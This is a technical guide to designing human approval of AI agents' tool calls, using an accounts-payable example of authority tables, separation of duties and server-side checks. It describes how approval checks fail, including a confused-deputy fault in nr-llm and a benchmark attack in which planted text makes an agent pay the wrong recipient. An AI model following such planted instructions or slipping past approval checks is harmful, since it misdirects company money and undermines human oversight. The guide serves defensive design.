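| Action | Condition | Who may approve | Currently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and orders, match them, save a draft payment | The requester may see the data | No approval needed | – |
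| Pay a supplier | Up to €5,000 to that supplier in one day | One payment approver or senior payment approver | Ben or Chloe |
| Pay a supplier | Above €5,000 and up to €50,000 to that supplier in one day | One senior payment approver | Chloe |
| Pay a supplier | Above €50,000 to that supplier in one day | Two different people from these two roles, at least one of them senior | Chloe and Ben |
| Enter or change a supplier's bank details | Any amount | One supplier records approver | Eli |
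| Anything else | – | Nobody, so the software refuses the call | – |

The limits apply to a supplier's total for the day, so splitting a large payment into several small ones doesn't avoid them. Ben may approve the €4,200 payment. If the agent proposes another €1,500 to the same supplier that afternoon, the total comes to €5,700 and the second payment needs Chloe's approval.

A limit per supplier doesn't cap the total Ben can release. With 40 suppliers, he could approve €200,000 in a day without exceeding his authority. When Ana typed each payment by hand, her typing speed kept the total down. The agent can prepare 40 payments in minutes, so the company may want to add a daily limit for each approver. That decision belongs to whoever owns the payment policy.

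Eli's row has no amount because when bank details change, the software can't predict how much the company will pay into the new account over the coming years. The table deals with new recipients by including new suppliers in this row, so Eli approves every account before it receives money. When Chloe considers the €18,400 payment, Eli has already checked the account number, so she can concentrate on whether the company owes the money. Eli can't release payments, and Ben and Chloe can't change where they go, so a fraudster would have to deceive two people.

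The row for payments above €50,000 follows a common arrangement in bank mandates, in which one signature must come from a senior group and the other may come from a junior one. Ben can't release €60,000 on his own, or €6,000. His signature provides a second check, and the payment is authorized only by the two signatures together. No large payment can go out while Chloe is on holiday, so the company should appoint a second senior approver before it needs one.

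The company also has to guard the table itself, because anyone who can edit it can give themselves any authority in it. The prescription rules suggest having one person enter a change and a second, who holds the kind of authority being changed, confirm it. If the company keeps the table in a file alongside its code, required reviewers on the deployment can enforce this. The reviewers should then include someone from finance, because a developer can check that the file is well formed but not that Ben's new limit is right.

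### Roles and attributes

The table combines two kinds of permission. A *role-based* permission gives a right to everyone who holds a particular role. Ben may approve payments because he is a payment approver. When he changes jobs, the company transfers the role to his successor, and only the last column of the table changes. Software would fill in that column from the staff directory.

An *attribute-based* permission depends on comparing facts about the person, the action and the circumstances. The payment limits are of this kind. For a call that one person may approve, the software tests whether

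*amount of this call + amount already approved for this supplier today ≤ the reviewer's limit*

With nothing else approved that day, the €4,200 payment passes the test for Ben because 4,200 ≤ 5,000. The €18,400 payment exceeds his limit but is within Chloe's limit of €50,000. The test isn't needed for Ben and the bank details because he doesn't hold the role in that row.

The company could in principle use only roles or only attributes, but neither would work well alone. With roles alone, it would need a separate role for each combination of conditions. Three payment bands in four countries require 12 roles, and splitting each country into two business units raises that to 24. Someone has to assign and review all of them, and the software still has to read the amount to know which role a payment requires. This is a large part of why OWASP generally prefers attributes, as mentioned earlier.

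If the company uses only attributes, it avoids the surplus of roles but cannot easily answer when auditors ask, as they are sure to, who can approve a payment of €30,000. Someone has to evaluate the rule for every employee, and the answer may change when an unrelated fact in a personnel file changes. A role, by contrast, gives a short list of names. The company can keep both the list and the rules short by using roles to decide who may approve a kind of action and attributes to set the limits of that authority.

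The comparison should use Ben's limit from the company's own records, the supplier's total from the payment system and the amount from the stored call. If any of these came from the conversation, someone could change the result by typing a different value there.

### How much reviewing the tiers require

Suppose the agent makes 400 tool calls on a busy day and reviewing one takes a person three minutes. Of these calls, 300 only read data, 95 need one reviewer and five need two.

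| | Calls | Reviews | Time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything reviewed once | 400 | 400 | 20 hours |
| With tiers: reads | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| With tiers: one reviewer | 95 | 95 | 4.75 hours |
| With tiers: two reviewers | 5 | 10 | 0.5 hours |
| With tiers: total | 400 | 105 | 5.25 hours |

Reviewing everything would take two and a half people working eight-hour days, which would leave the company little reason to use the agent. With tiers, review takes about two thirds of one person's day. All the time saved comes from the reads. Sending the five largest payments to a second reviewer adds only 15 minutes, so there is little reason to skip that step. Even if each reviewer spent ten minutes on each of these five payments, the total would rise only to about 6.4 hours.

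The limits also determine who does the work. If 70 of the 95 calls are payments within Ben's limit, 20 need Chloe and five need Eli, then, including the five joint approvals by Ben and Chloe, Ben spends 3.75 hours a day on reviews, Chloe 1.25 hours and Eli 15 minutes. Lowering Ben's limit would move payments to Chloe and leave her less time for each of the large ones, even though it would look like a stricter control.

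There is some evidence that human oversight is expensive. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that it made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent, while language model use made up 20 to 25%. These figures cover one agent, and Pan says they will differ elsewhere. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale.

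A company can cut the load further with standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a pattern once and later calls that match it run without review. If 40 of the 95 calls were regular bills, this would save two hours a day. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations if each can be revoked and is limited to a specific command, argument pattern or resource. High-risk operations should be ineligible, or the reviewer should have to reconfirm their approval at set intervals. AWS rules out wildcard approvals, which cover every future action of a type, because they remove human oversight of that type.

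A suitable standing approval for the company's rent would name the landlord, the bank account, a maximum amount and an end date. Naming the account matters most. If the approval named only the landlord and someone later changed the landlord's bank details, the agent would pay the rent to the new account without asking anyone. Since a standing approval replaces a series of ordinary ones, only a person whose limit covers the payments should be able to give it.

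### Habitual approval

All of this assumes that reviewers look at what they approve. According to AWS's guidance, sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. Leiva compares the phrase "human in the loop" to a form that people sign without reading. The analyst Fern Halper, also speaking to TechTarget, warns of automation bias, in which people accept whatever an automated system gives them. Halper also warns that reviewers who no longer do the work gradually stop knowing it well enough to judge it. Chloe can spot an odd invoice because she handled thousands of them as a clerk. If the agent does the matching from now on, her successor may never acquire that skill.

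These are opinions from people with relevant experience, without measurements to support them. Better evidence exists for other kinds of prompt. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review of studies on prescribing software, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Such rates would be expected if clinicians had stopped paying attention to the alerts, but many of the alerts were of little use for the patient concerned, and overriding those was the right decision. For agents, Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. This rate is ambiguous too, since people who read every prompt would also approve most of a good agent's actions. Measuring inattention requires knowing how many of the approved actions were wrong.

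People dismiss some prompts far more often than others. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates but only a third of Firefox's, and only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing. If people dismissed warnings purely by reflex, the kind of warning and its design would hardly matter. The objection that people always click "yes" is therefore too strong, although designers still have to give people a reason to read a prompt.

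Tiers may help reviewers catch errors, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a tool among other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If two of the agent's 400 calls are wrong on a given day, a reviewer who sees every call meets an error once in 200 calls. If both errors are among the 100 calls that the tiers send for review, the rate rises to one in 50. Checking an invoice differs a good deal from scanning a picture, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but filtering out harmless calls should still help reviewers notice errors.

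With fewer reviews, however, nobody will see an error that falls among the 300 free calls. Tiers therefore work only if the calls are sorted correctly, and the company should keep checking that they are. Reviewing ten of the free calls each day, after they have run, would take half an hour. AWS recommends periodically checking the approval records for signs of fatigue and adjusting the thresholds. Pan asks where a checkpoint catches material problems or changes what the agent does, and where it only adds delay. Thareja and colleagues have built their platform to collect this kind of evidence by recording whether the assistant's advice solved a failed run, but they had no results when they wrote.

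Evidence of this sort can justify removing a review whose only purpose was to catch mistakes. If the agent has matched invoices to orders correctly for a year, the company can reasonably stop checking each match. But Chloe's approval of an €18,400 payment is also the company's agreement to pay, which a perfect record by the agent would not supply. The company could let the agent pay such amounts by itself, but that would mean giving it a payment limit, as the company once gave Ben one, and that decision belongs to the people who set Ben's limit.

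## Choosing the rule for who may approve a call

An authority table takes effort to write and maintain, so developers often use a simpler rule for who may approve a pending action. The table below shows how four common rules apply to Ana's three calls. In this example, the company's payment system lets Ana enter payments and lets Ben and Chloe release them, and Eli can edit supplier records himself.

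| Rule | €4,200 to a known supplier | €18,400 to a new supplier | Change of bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner: whoever owns the conversation may approve | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| General permission: anyone with an approver role may approve any call | Ben, Chloe, Eli | Ben, Chloe, Eli | Ben, Chloe, Eli |
| Could run it: only someone who could carry out the action themselves may approve | Nobody | Nobody | Eli |
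| Specific permission: only someone with a separate, limited permission to approve that action may do so | Ben, Chloe | Chloe | Eli |

The owner rule gives the wrong answer for all three calls. The general-permission rule admits the right people each time but also lets Eli approve payments, Ben exceed his limit, and both payment approvers change bank details. The could-run-it rule works for the bank details but fails for the payments, because the agent's payment call both enters and releases the money, and nobody at the company may do both. The software would get the payments right too if it checked only whether the person may release payments and whether the amount is within their limit.

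The specific-permission rule gets everything right because it is the authority table written as code. For an agent with different work, one of the simpler rules may be enough.

### When the owner is the right approver

A personal assistant that reads its user's email might propose to delete 300 old newsletters. The mailbox belongs to the user, who could delete the messages by hand, and nobody else has a better claim to decide. The approval step lets the user check that the deletion matches what they intended and doesn't include a letter from the bank. If the agent runs under the user's own account, as in Pegasus AI Studio, a mistaken approval can't let the agent do anything the user isn't allowed to do. A second reviewer would delay the work and have to read private mail.

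In a very small organisation, the owner may also be the only possible reviewer. Netresearch makes nr-llm, an extension for running AI agents inside TYPO3, a system for managing websites. According to the company's architecture decision record *ADR-173* (2026), every approval on an installation with one operator is a self-approval, and refusing self-approvals by default would leave work waiting forever on the installations that most need the extension.

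Even this rule works only if the code enforces it. nr-llm's design gave every stored conversation an owner, but Netresearch's *ADR-091* (2026) reports that the code loaded conversations by identifier alone, so anyone who had the identifier could read and continue another user's conversation.

The owner rule fails when an action uses rights that the owner doesn't hold, as when Ana's agent spends the company's money. In a shared conversation, Ana may not even be able to confirm the intent, because the request may be someone else's. For example, Ben might type "pay the printer's invoice as well" in a conversation that Ana owns.

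Other people's data can cause the same difficulty in a personal assistant. A user who asks it to forward a friend's medical letter can open the letter, but the friend may not have agreed to share it with anyone else. The user's account permits forwarding, so no permission check will detect the missing consent. A designer can at least put sharing in a higher tier than reading and show the user whose data the message contains.

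### How nr-llm repaired a general approval permission

In nr-llm, each agent run belongs to the user who started it. After an approval, the run resumes with that user's privileges, no matter who approved it. Netresearch chose this rule because the work is the owner's. In early August 2026, Netresearch's *ADR-130* (2026) added a permission that lets people decide on other users' runs. The company expected that only administrators could use it at first, since both approval screens were closed to everyone else, but a new module for editors added a third screen. Netresearch's *Backend user permissions* tells administrators to treat granting this permission as an explicit trust decision.

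Three days later, Netresearch's *ADR-133* (2026) described a fault in how these choices combined. Suppose an administrator starts a run, and the agent proposes a call to a tool that only administrators may use. A reviewer who has the general permission to decide on runs, but isn't an administrator, approves the call, and the tool runs with the administrator's privileges. The software checked that the reviewer could decide on runs and that the administrator could use the tool, but not whether the reviewer could use it.

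The pause exists so that someone with authority can look at the call before it runs, and in this case nobody with authority did. Although the administrator started the run and had every right to use the tool, they asked for a result and may never have seen this call, which the agent could have proposed because it misread a page.

Before nr-llm releases a call that changes something, it now looks up the reviewer's current account and applies the same permission check as if the reviewer were running the tool. Someone who reviews another user's run therefore needs the right to use the tool, as well as either the general permission or administrator status. If the check fails, nr-llm logs the reviewer, the tool and the reason, and puts the run back in the queue for someone else to decide. Once approved, the run still continues under its owner's account.

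The check skips calls that only read, because they change nothing and still run only if the owner's permissions allow it. Netresearch accepts that a reviewer can therefore approve a read that they couldn't perform themselves. The reviewer can't open the other user's run to see the result, but according to Netresearch's *Running tools*, whatever a tool returns is sent to the language model's provider. A company with confidential records may want to check reads as well.

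To make this distinction, the software has to know which calls write. Netresearch's *ADR-134* explains that each built-in tool declares its effect in code, where an administrator can't relabel a write as a read. Netresearch can't inspect the code of tools on outside servers, so nr-llm treats all of them as tools that write, even a search tool.

A service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, may approve reads but not writes. Service accounts in nr-llm have no user record, so part of the tool check would have nothing to examine, and a program could pass a check that a person would fail. nr-llm also refuses reviewers whose accounts an administrator has deleted or disabled, because they have no current permissions to check.

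Netresearch made the repair before it was urgent. When it wrote ADR-133, none of nr-llm's built-in tools could change anything, although tools from outside servers could. *Running tools* now lists six built-in tools that write.

The repaired design would still cause trouble in accounts payable, because one decision covers every call the model proposed in the same turn, and nr-llm refuses an approval if the reviewer isn't allowed to make all of the writes. Ana's three calls would never run, because Chloe can't approve the bank details and Eli can't approve the payments. Her company needs a separate decision for each call.

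The check is also coarse, because it relies largely on whether a tool declares that it requires an administrator. Netresearch's *ADR-171* (2026), a proposal written four days after the repair, acknowledges that reviewers can still approve a change to a record they have no rights to, and that the software hides the preview of the change from those reviewers. A similar check in a payment system would ignore the amount, as Ably's earlier sample did.

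### The confused deputy and the execution identity

Netresearch describes its fault as a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing information. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to the file.

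The compiler's code was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. It then had two sources of authority, the user and its own permission, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. A list of forbidden names wouldn't have solved this, since it would have needed a new entry for every new sensitive file. Tymshare let programs switch explicitly between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, references that both identify an object and carry the right to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so couldn't pass one to the compiler.

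An agent with an approval step can draw on the authority of the requester's account, the reviewer's account and its own. The designer has to decide which of these accounts is the execution identity.

| Execution identity | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The requester, Ana | The agent can't exceed Ana's rights | The payment system rejects payments that Chloe has approved |
| The reviewer, Chloe | The payment system applies Chloe's own limit and logs her name | The agent could use her other rights in later steps, and the call fails if she may release payments but not enter them |
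| The agent's service account | The agent can complete work that no single employee may do alone | The payment system can't tell who approved, so everything depends on the agent's approval check |

Running the call as Chloe also requires a way for her to lend the agent her rights for one action, usually a delegated token.

With a service account, the company should give the agent only the rights its work needs. Netresearch's *ADR-029* (2026) makes a similar choice for programs that run unattended: each acts as a named technical user with its own access, instead of relying on one switch that trusts them all. Astrocyte's *ADR-002* (2026), a design record from another software project, goes further for an agent that acts on a user's behalf. The agent may do only what both its own permissions and the user's permissions allow. That suits Ana's reading and drafting, but not the release of a payment.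 For a call that needs approval, the software should instead require that

*the service account can make the call, and the requester may ask for it, and the reviewer may approve it*

A wide permission for one of the three can't make up for a missing permission for another.

A company can also avoid most of this by having people approve the agent's work in the software they already use. Packagist's *hn / typo3-agent* describes a TYPO3 agent that acts with the permissions of the user who started the chat and never changes the live website. People review and publish its changes through TYPO3's ordinary publishing process. Ana's agent could likewise save drafts under Ana's account, and Chloe could release them in the payment system under her own. Chloe would have to open another program, and the agent couldn't continue on its own after the approval. Many companies would still be better off, because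 they would keep a release step they already trust and the agent would need no approval check for payments.

### When approving and doing are different jobs

Under the could-run-it rule, reviewers can approve only what they could do alone, so approval never gives anyone new power. The rule also needs no new permissions, which is one reason Netresearch chose it.

The could-run-it rule fails when a company has deliberately separated approving from doing. For example, a company may let directors sign off payments but not enter them, so that no director can create a payment and approve it alone. Under this rule, the software refuses a director's approval. The obvious workaround is to give the director the right to enter payments, which would let the agent work but would also let the director create and approve a payment alone.

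The rule can also let the wrong person approve a call. A database engineer may have technical permission to delete customer records because maintenance requires it, while only the head of customer service may decide whether a record should be deleted. Under the could-run-it rule, the engineer can approve the deletion but the head of customer service can't.

Atlar, a payments platform, applies the test to the requester. According to Atlar's *Change request*, a user needs permission to alter roles before proposing a change to one, and a second user must then approve the change. This keeps people from filling the reviewers' queue with requests for changes they have no permission to make, but it doesn't determine who the second user should be.

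A specific permission handles the director and the engineer correctly because it doesn't infer authority from technical access, but it requires the company to know who its approvers are. ADR-171 states that Netresearch built a separate approver role before meeting anyone who wanted one, and that perhaps nobody holds it in practice. Before adding such a role, a designer should find out who approves the action today. If the person who requests the action always approves it, a separate role will only delay the work.

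### Separation of duties and self-approval

Separation of duties is older than computers, and accounts payable is a standard example. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) divides a purchase into four steps: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. Someone who can do all four can order from a fictitious company and pay it for goods that never arrive, whereas people who each do one step would have to conspire to commit the same fraud.

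The rule also appears in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. Control AC-5, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires an organisation to identify the duties it needs to separate and set access rights accordingly. According to its discussion, people who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. At Ana's company, whoever edits the authority table should therefore not be able to edit the approval log.

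Conflicts can also span several systems, according to the fuller text in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*. For example, the service account for Ana's agent can change a supplier's bank details in one system and pay that supplier in another, though no employee is allowed to do both. The separation between Eli and Chloe now depends entirely on the approval check. If that check fails, a single forged letter could redirect a payment and get it released. Two service accounts would help, as long as the agent can't use both without approval.

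A company can separate duties *statically*, by never giving one person both roles, or *dynamically*, by letting a person hold both roles but not use them on the same transaction. Nash and Poland, responding to Clark and Wilson, described a dynamic policy found in real businesses. The access controls in the US government's security criteria of the time could not enforce it alone. An agent often needs dynamic separation. Chloe may ask it to pay a courier one day, and the next day she may approve payments that Ana requested. Her role is the same on both days, so the software has to compare the reviewer with the requester of each call.

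nr-llm makes this comparison optional. Netresearch's *ADR-172* (2026) allows self-approval by default and gives each agent configuration a setting that requires a second approver. Netresearch rejected a single setting for the whole installation because an agent that edits pages carries more risk than one that only reads them. When the setting is on, the software refuses an approval from the user who started the run. Administrators get no exemption, since being allowed to act on every run doesn't make someone a second pair of eyes on their own request. If nobody else can approve, the run simply waits.

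When the setting is off, an operator may still believe that a second person reviews every write. nr-llm therefore labels runs that were approved by the same user who started them, so an auditor can find them without comparing user IDs.

However, the software compares accounts, and an account doesn't always correspond to one person. If Ana and Ben share a login, the setting blocks Ben from approving Ana's request, even though he is a second person. If Ana has two logins, she can make a request with one and approve it with the other. In nr-llm, a run started by a service account has no human initiator, so the setting doesn't restrict anyone. If Ana schedules the agent to process the post every night under such an account and later becomes a payment approver, she could approve the payments it requests unless the company records her as the requester. In a shared conversation, the requester is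 the person whose message led to the call. If two people contributed, it is safest to bar both from approving it.

### Two-person approval

A ban on self-approval requires one reviewer besides the requester. *Dual authorisation*, or two-person control, requires two authorised reviewers. Control AC-3(2) in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* requires two authorised individuals to approve an action before it runs. The catalogue also lists dual authorisation for deleting backups and wiping storage media, both of which agents that manage servers may well propose.

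The company should decide whether the requester can count as one of the two approvers. Ana can't, so a €60,000 payment she requests needs approval from both Ben and Chloe. If Chloe requests the payment and the company counts her request as approval, only Ben still needs to approve it. If the company doesn't count it, two other people must approve the payment, including another senior approver.

A second approver can catch mistakes as well as fraud. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, the documentation for a feature of its data platform, mentions compromised accounts, insiders, and errors such as giving a role too many rights. Snowflake is promoting its own product. The benefit also depends on the second person checking the request independently. If Ben sees that Chloe has already approved, he may assume she did the checking. Hiding the first answer until both have decided would reduce this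 risk.

AC-3(2)'s discussion suggests rotating approval duty among people to make collusion harder, which a company with only two payment approvers can't do. It also advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvers when an emergency needs an immediate response. A supplier's payment can usually wait until Monday, but an agent's request to disconnect a hacked server at night may need a rule that lets one person approve it.

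### Whether another agent may approve

Some products let one agent approve another's calls. In MCPlexer's *Tool Approvals*, a session can't approve its own call, but a different session can, including a supervisory agent's. Overslash, a pre-release product, uses a chain of identities in which an agent may approve calls from a subagent below it. The agent may approve its own calls only if a person has enabled this for the connection.

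Both products stop an agent from automatically approving its own calls, which is useful. But neither a separate session nor a higher place in the chain gives an agent authority to release money. If Ana's agent creates a subagent to make the €18,400 payment and then approves the subagent's call, the approval still rests on Ana's authority, as it would under the owner rule, and Ana has no authority to release the money.

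An agent's judgment may also not be independent. The Rust Project, which maintains a programming language, warns contributors that language models sometimes prefer text written by language models, particularly by the same model. It recommends treating a model's review as advisory and not relying on the model that wrote a change as its only reviewer. The warning is about code, but two agents that read the same forged letter could easily make the same mistake about a payment.

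KARECTL's *ADR-0010 — Two-Person Review Rule* (2025) is a compromise for a research system. A request to release material needs two reviews. An agent always performs the first, and a person with a checker role on the project must perform the second. This doesn't meet AC-3(2)'s requirement for two individuals because only one human approves the release, though the agent may well find problems that a person would miss.

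In accounts payable, a reviewing agent could safely reject a call, ask for a second reviewer or attach a note for Chloe. It could also approve payments up to a limit if the company had given it one. That limit belongs in the authority table, like anyone else's.

### Who may reject a call

More people should be able to reject a call than to approve it, because a rejection normally leaves things as they were. nr-llm's tool check therefore applies only to approvals. If it also applied to rejections, a reviewer who noticed a dangerous call but couldn't run the tool themselves couldn't reject it, and somebody else could still approve it. For the same reason, the person who started a run may reject it even when the second-approver setting is on.

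To reject a call, a person must still have the right to decide on the run, and Netresearch's *ADR-132* (2026) requires a rejection, like an approval, to identify the turn that the reviewer saw. At the hypothetical company, Ana should be able to reject all three calls, since she may be the first to notice a misread invoice, and so should Ben, Chloe and Eli. Dev can read the conversation, but his job is support, so he can report a suspicious call to Ana instead of rejecting it. Some systems make it harder for requesters to withdraw a request. When SAP's four-eyes setting skips a workflow's initiator as an approver, the request doesn't appear in that person's approval list, so they would need another way to cancel it.

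A rejection can also stop more than the reviewer intended. According to Netresearch's *Agent runs*, denying a turn ends the whole run, whereas ADR-172 describes the run continuing so that the model receives the refusal. If the run ended, Eli's rejection of the bank details would also cancel two payments he had no reason to stop. Deciding on each call separately would avoid this.

Rejecting a call should require the same authority as approving it when inaction is the dangerous choice. For example, if an agent proposes to block a stolen company card, anyone who can reject the call can keep the card working. Editing a call always requires approval authority, because a reviewer who changes a payment from €18,400 to €4,000 is approving a new payment.

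### A table for choosing a rule

One agent may need several of these rules, since the choice depends on the action.

| Situation | Who may approve | Execution identity | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal assistant uses its user's own account and data | The conversation's owner | The owner | Verify ownership on the server, and treat other people's data separately |
| Every member of a small team has the same authority over everything the agent does | Anyone with the general approval permission | A service account limited to the team's work | Change the rule as soon as members' authority differs |
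| People may already carry out the action alone, and the company doesn't separate approving from doing | Anyone who could run that exact call | The requester, if permitted, or a limited service account | Check the record and the amount as well as the tool |
| The action spends company money, or approving and doing are different jobs | Someone with a specific, limited approval permission | A limited service account | Refuse approval by the requester |
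| One mistake could cause severe or permanent damage | Two people with authority over the action | A limited service account | Decide whether the requester counts, and plan for emergencies |
| An existing system already has a trusted release step | Whoever may release the action in that system | The requester for the draft, the reviewer for the release | Give the agent no right to release anything |

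## Inspecting the tool name and arguments before accepting a decision

To apply any rule a company sets for its approvers, the server needs facts about the call, such as the tool, the amount and the supplier's record. When Ben presses "approve", his browser sends little more than an identifier and his answer. The server has to look up the rest before it accepts the decision, because the framework may run the call immediately afterwards.

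### The procedure in order

```
approve(request):
    reviewer = authenticate(request)
    require reviewer may use the approval function
    action = load_pending(request.action_id)     # from the server's own store
    tool   = find_tool(action.provider, action.tool_name, action.version)
    args   = parse(action.arguments, tool.schema)
    target = resolve(args)                       # exact supplier, account, record
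    effect = work_out_effect(tool, args, target)
    tier   = look_up_tier(effect)                # unknown effect: highest tier
    in one step:
        total = amounts already approved that count towards the limit
        require reviewer may approve this effect in this tier, given total
        record the approval and add its amount to the total
```

If any check fails, the server refuses the approval and leaves the action pending for someone else. A rejection needs only a signed-in reviewer, the stored action and the right to reject it, so that a reviewer can still reject a call with malformed arguments.

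As with Neuron, the server has to read the pending action from its own storage. TanStack AI, a library for adding AI chat and agents to web applications, offers a setup that needs no database. According to its *Tool Approval* guide, the browser sends back the message history with the decision, and the server rebuilds the paused call from that history. The guide's example is a transfer of funds. If the server compared this rebuilt call with Ben's limit, it would be checking an amount that his browser supplied. An application that pays suppliers should save each call on the server when it pauses.

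Next the server identifies the tool. Two providers can each offer a tool called `pay_supplier`, and one provider can change what its tool does without renaming it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. The company should keep a list of the tools it has reviewed, with their providers and versions, and refuse all others. A version number helps only if the company controls the updates, since an outside provider can change the code on its own server without changing the number.

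*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a security layer that keeps two lists of tools. The agent sees the first, a catalogue that may contain descriptions written by third parties. The security check uses the second, which holds reviewed tool identities, argument formats and kinds of effect. A misleading description can therefore influence what the agent proposes, but not how the check classifies the proposal.

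Parsing turns the arguments into values that the software can compare. In German notation, 4.200 means four thousand two hundred, but many programs read it as 4.2, so an amount above the approval limit could pass the check. The tool's schema, which defines the arguments it accepts, should require a positive number and a named currency. The parser should reject any argument the schema doesn't define.

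The parsed arguments may still not identify a single record. An agent might propose to pay "Keller Print" when the register holds two suppliers of that name. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a work-order system whose 85 tools accept such descriptions and search for matching records. If no match scores highly enough, the tool returns the candidates for the agent to choose from. In a test of 50 tasks, wrong or invented identifiers caused 14 errors when the model had to supply exact IDs, and two when the tools searched for the record. For a payment, a high similarity score is a poor reason to choose an account. The software should resolve the name before it requests approval, show the reviewer the exact supplier and account, and refuse the call if more than one record still fits.

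To work out a call's effect, the server needs a description of what each tool does to which records. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines permissions over resources, such as the calendar entries for one day, instead of over tools. Each application supplies a function that works out which resources and actions a call needs. The framework subtracts whatever the granted permissions cover and allows the call only if nothing remains. This check depends on the application's functions being correct. If a calendar application classes a deletion as a read, the framework will allow the deletion under a read permission. The subtraction must also never remove more than a permission covers. Sharma and Grossman call a function sound even if it rounds time intervals up, but rounding up could let an agent reach entries outside the hours that the user granted.

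Pan and Hou adjust a tool's risk level (low, medium, high or critical) according to the call's effect when the call arrives. The level rises by one if, for example, the call affects more than ten records or nobody can undo it. It falls by one if the call affects a single record, and by another if it stays within the user's own store. Calls that end up at high or critical need approval. A change of bank details that started at high would affect one record in one store, so by this formula it would fall two levels to low and run without approval. The accounts-payable tiers avoid this because no property of a call can lower them. Pan and Hou counted 23 needless increases in risk level among 1,247 calls that changed something over four weeks, but that figure doesn't include increases the system should have made and didn't.

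Their system checks a call in much the same order before it asks anyone for approval: the format of the arguments, the role's right to use the tool, the records within its scope, and the risk. A company needs these checks before approval too, because they determine whether to ask for it and whom to ask. When the reviewer responds, the server has to check the reviewer's rights as well as the agent's.

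### One click for three calls

Suppose the approval screen shows Ana's three calls with a single "approve all" button, and Ben presses it. He is signed in and is allowed to use the approval function. The server then processes the calls one at a time.

| Call | What the server finds | What the authority table requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €4,200 | A known supplier, with nothing else approved for it today | A payment approver with a limit of at least €4,200 | Accepted |
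| Pay €18,400 | A new supplier, with nothing else approved for it today | A senior payment approver | Refused, still pending for Chloe |
| Change bank details | An existing supplier's record | A supplier records approver | Refused, still pending for Eli |

The server could instead refuse all three because Ben lacks authority over two of them. That is simpler to program and prevents Ben from thinking he approved everything. But the three calls would stay pending forever, as they would in nr-llm. The company could avoid mixed batches by having the agent propose one call at a time. The agent would then have to wait for each answer before preparing the next payment.

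Deciding call by call suits independent calls better. The server has to tell Ben which approval it accepted, and it must not record the two it refused as rejections, because nobody with authority has rejected those calls. This approach also needs a framework that accepts decisions separately. Neuron does, but it holds the whole run until the last answer arrives, so the €4,200 payment would wait for Chloe and Eli. With the OpenAI Agents SDK, an application can resume after deciding only some of the calls. Those calls can continue while the others pause the run again, according to OpenAI's guide.

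Some calls depend on each other. If the agent proposes to change a supplier's bank details and to pay the same supplier, the order determines which account receives the money. The server should hold the payment until Eli has decided on the change, then show the payment's reviewer the account that will apply. If two calls make sense only together, such as booking a cost out of one budget and into another, the server should accept both or neither. The developer can define these as one tool with one effect, so that the agent can't propose only one of them.

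A single call can also contain several actions. When an OpenAI agent operates a computer's screen, for example, one pending approval can cover moving the pointer and clicking. The application has to inspect every action in the call and should apply the strictest tier among them to the whole call.

### Why the tool's name is not enough

The same transfer tool can move €20 or €20,000, so a permission to approve "transfers" does little to define what its holder may do. Checking the amount as well would not catch a wrong recipient. In ToolFence's main example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the company named in a bill, but planted text causes the agent to use the same tool to pay $100 to someone else.

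Li and colleagues tested their system, ToolFence, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks such as banking while attackers plant instructions in the data it reads. They sorted the attacks into 524 that make the agent use a different tool and 85 that keep the intended tool but change an argument. One defence they compared asks a model which tools the task needs and removes the rest. With the language model Qwen3-max, this cut the share of successful attacks from 21.2% to 1.5%. Checking tool names therefore stops most of these attacks, as expected when so many use a different tool. But this defence also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 66.3% to 48.3%, because it sometimes removed tools that the task needed. ToolFence, which also checks arguments, let no attacks through and completed 64.3% of the tasks.

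The source of an argument matters as well as its value. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes an agent that has to refund a payment of 10.00. The agent must look up who sent the money and return it to that person. If it supplies a recipient without the lookup, the system refuses the refund. Ana's company can apply the same rule to every payment by requiring the account number to come from the supplier register. A number that appears only in a letter would then fail the check.

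### When the arguments hide the effect

The amount and the account describe nearly everything that matters about a payment. Other tools take a program or an instruction as an argument, and its effect may depend on things the argument doesn't contain.

| Tool | What the reviewer can see | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Shell, which runs commands on a computer | The command | The contents of any script that the command starts |
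| SQL, the language of most databases | The statement | How many records it matches, and any stored code it sets off |
| General web request | The address and the data to send | What the receiving service does with the data |
| Starting another agent | The instruction in ordinary language | Every call that the new agent will choose |

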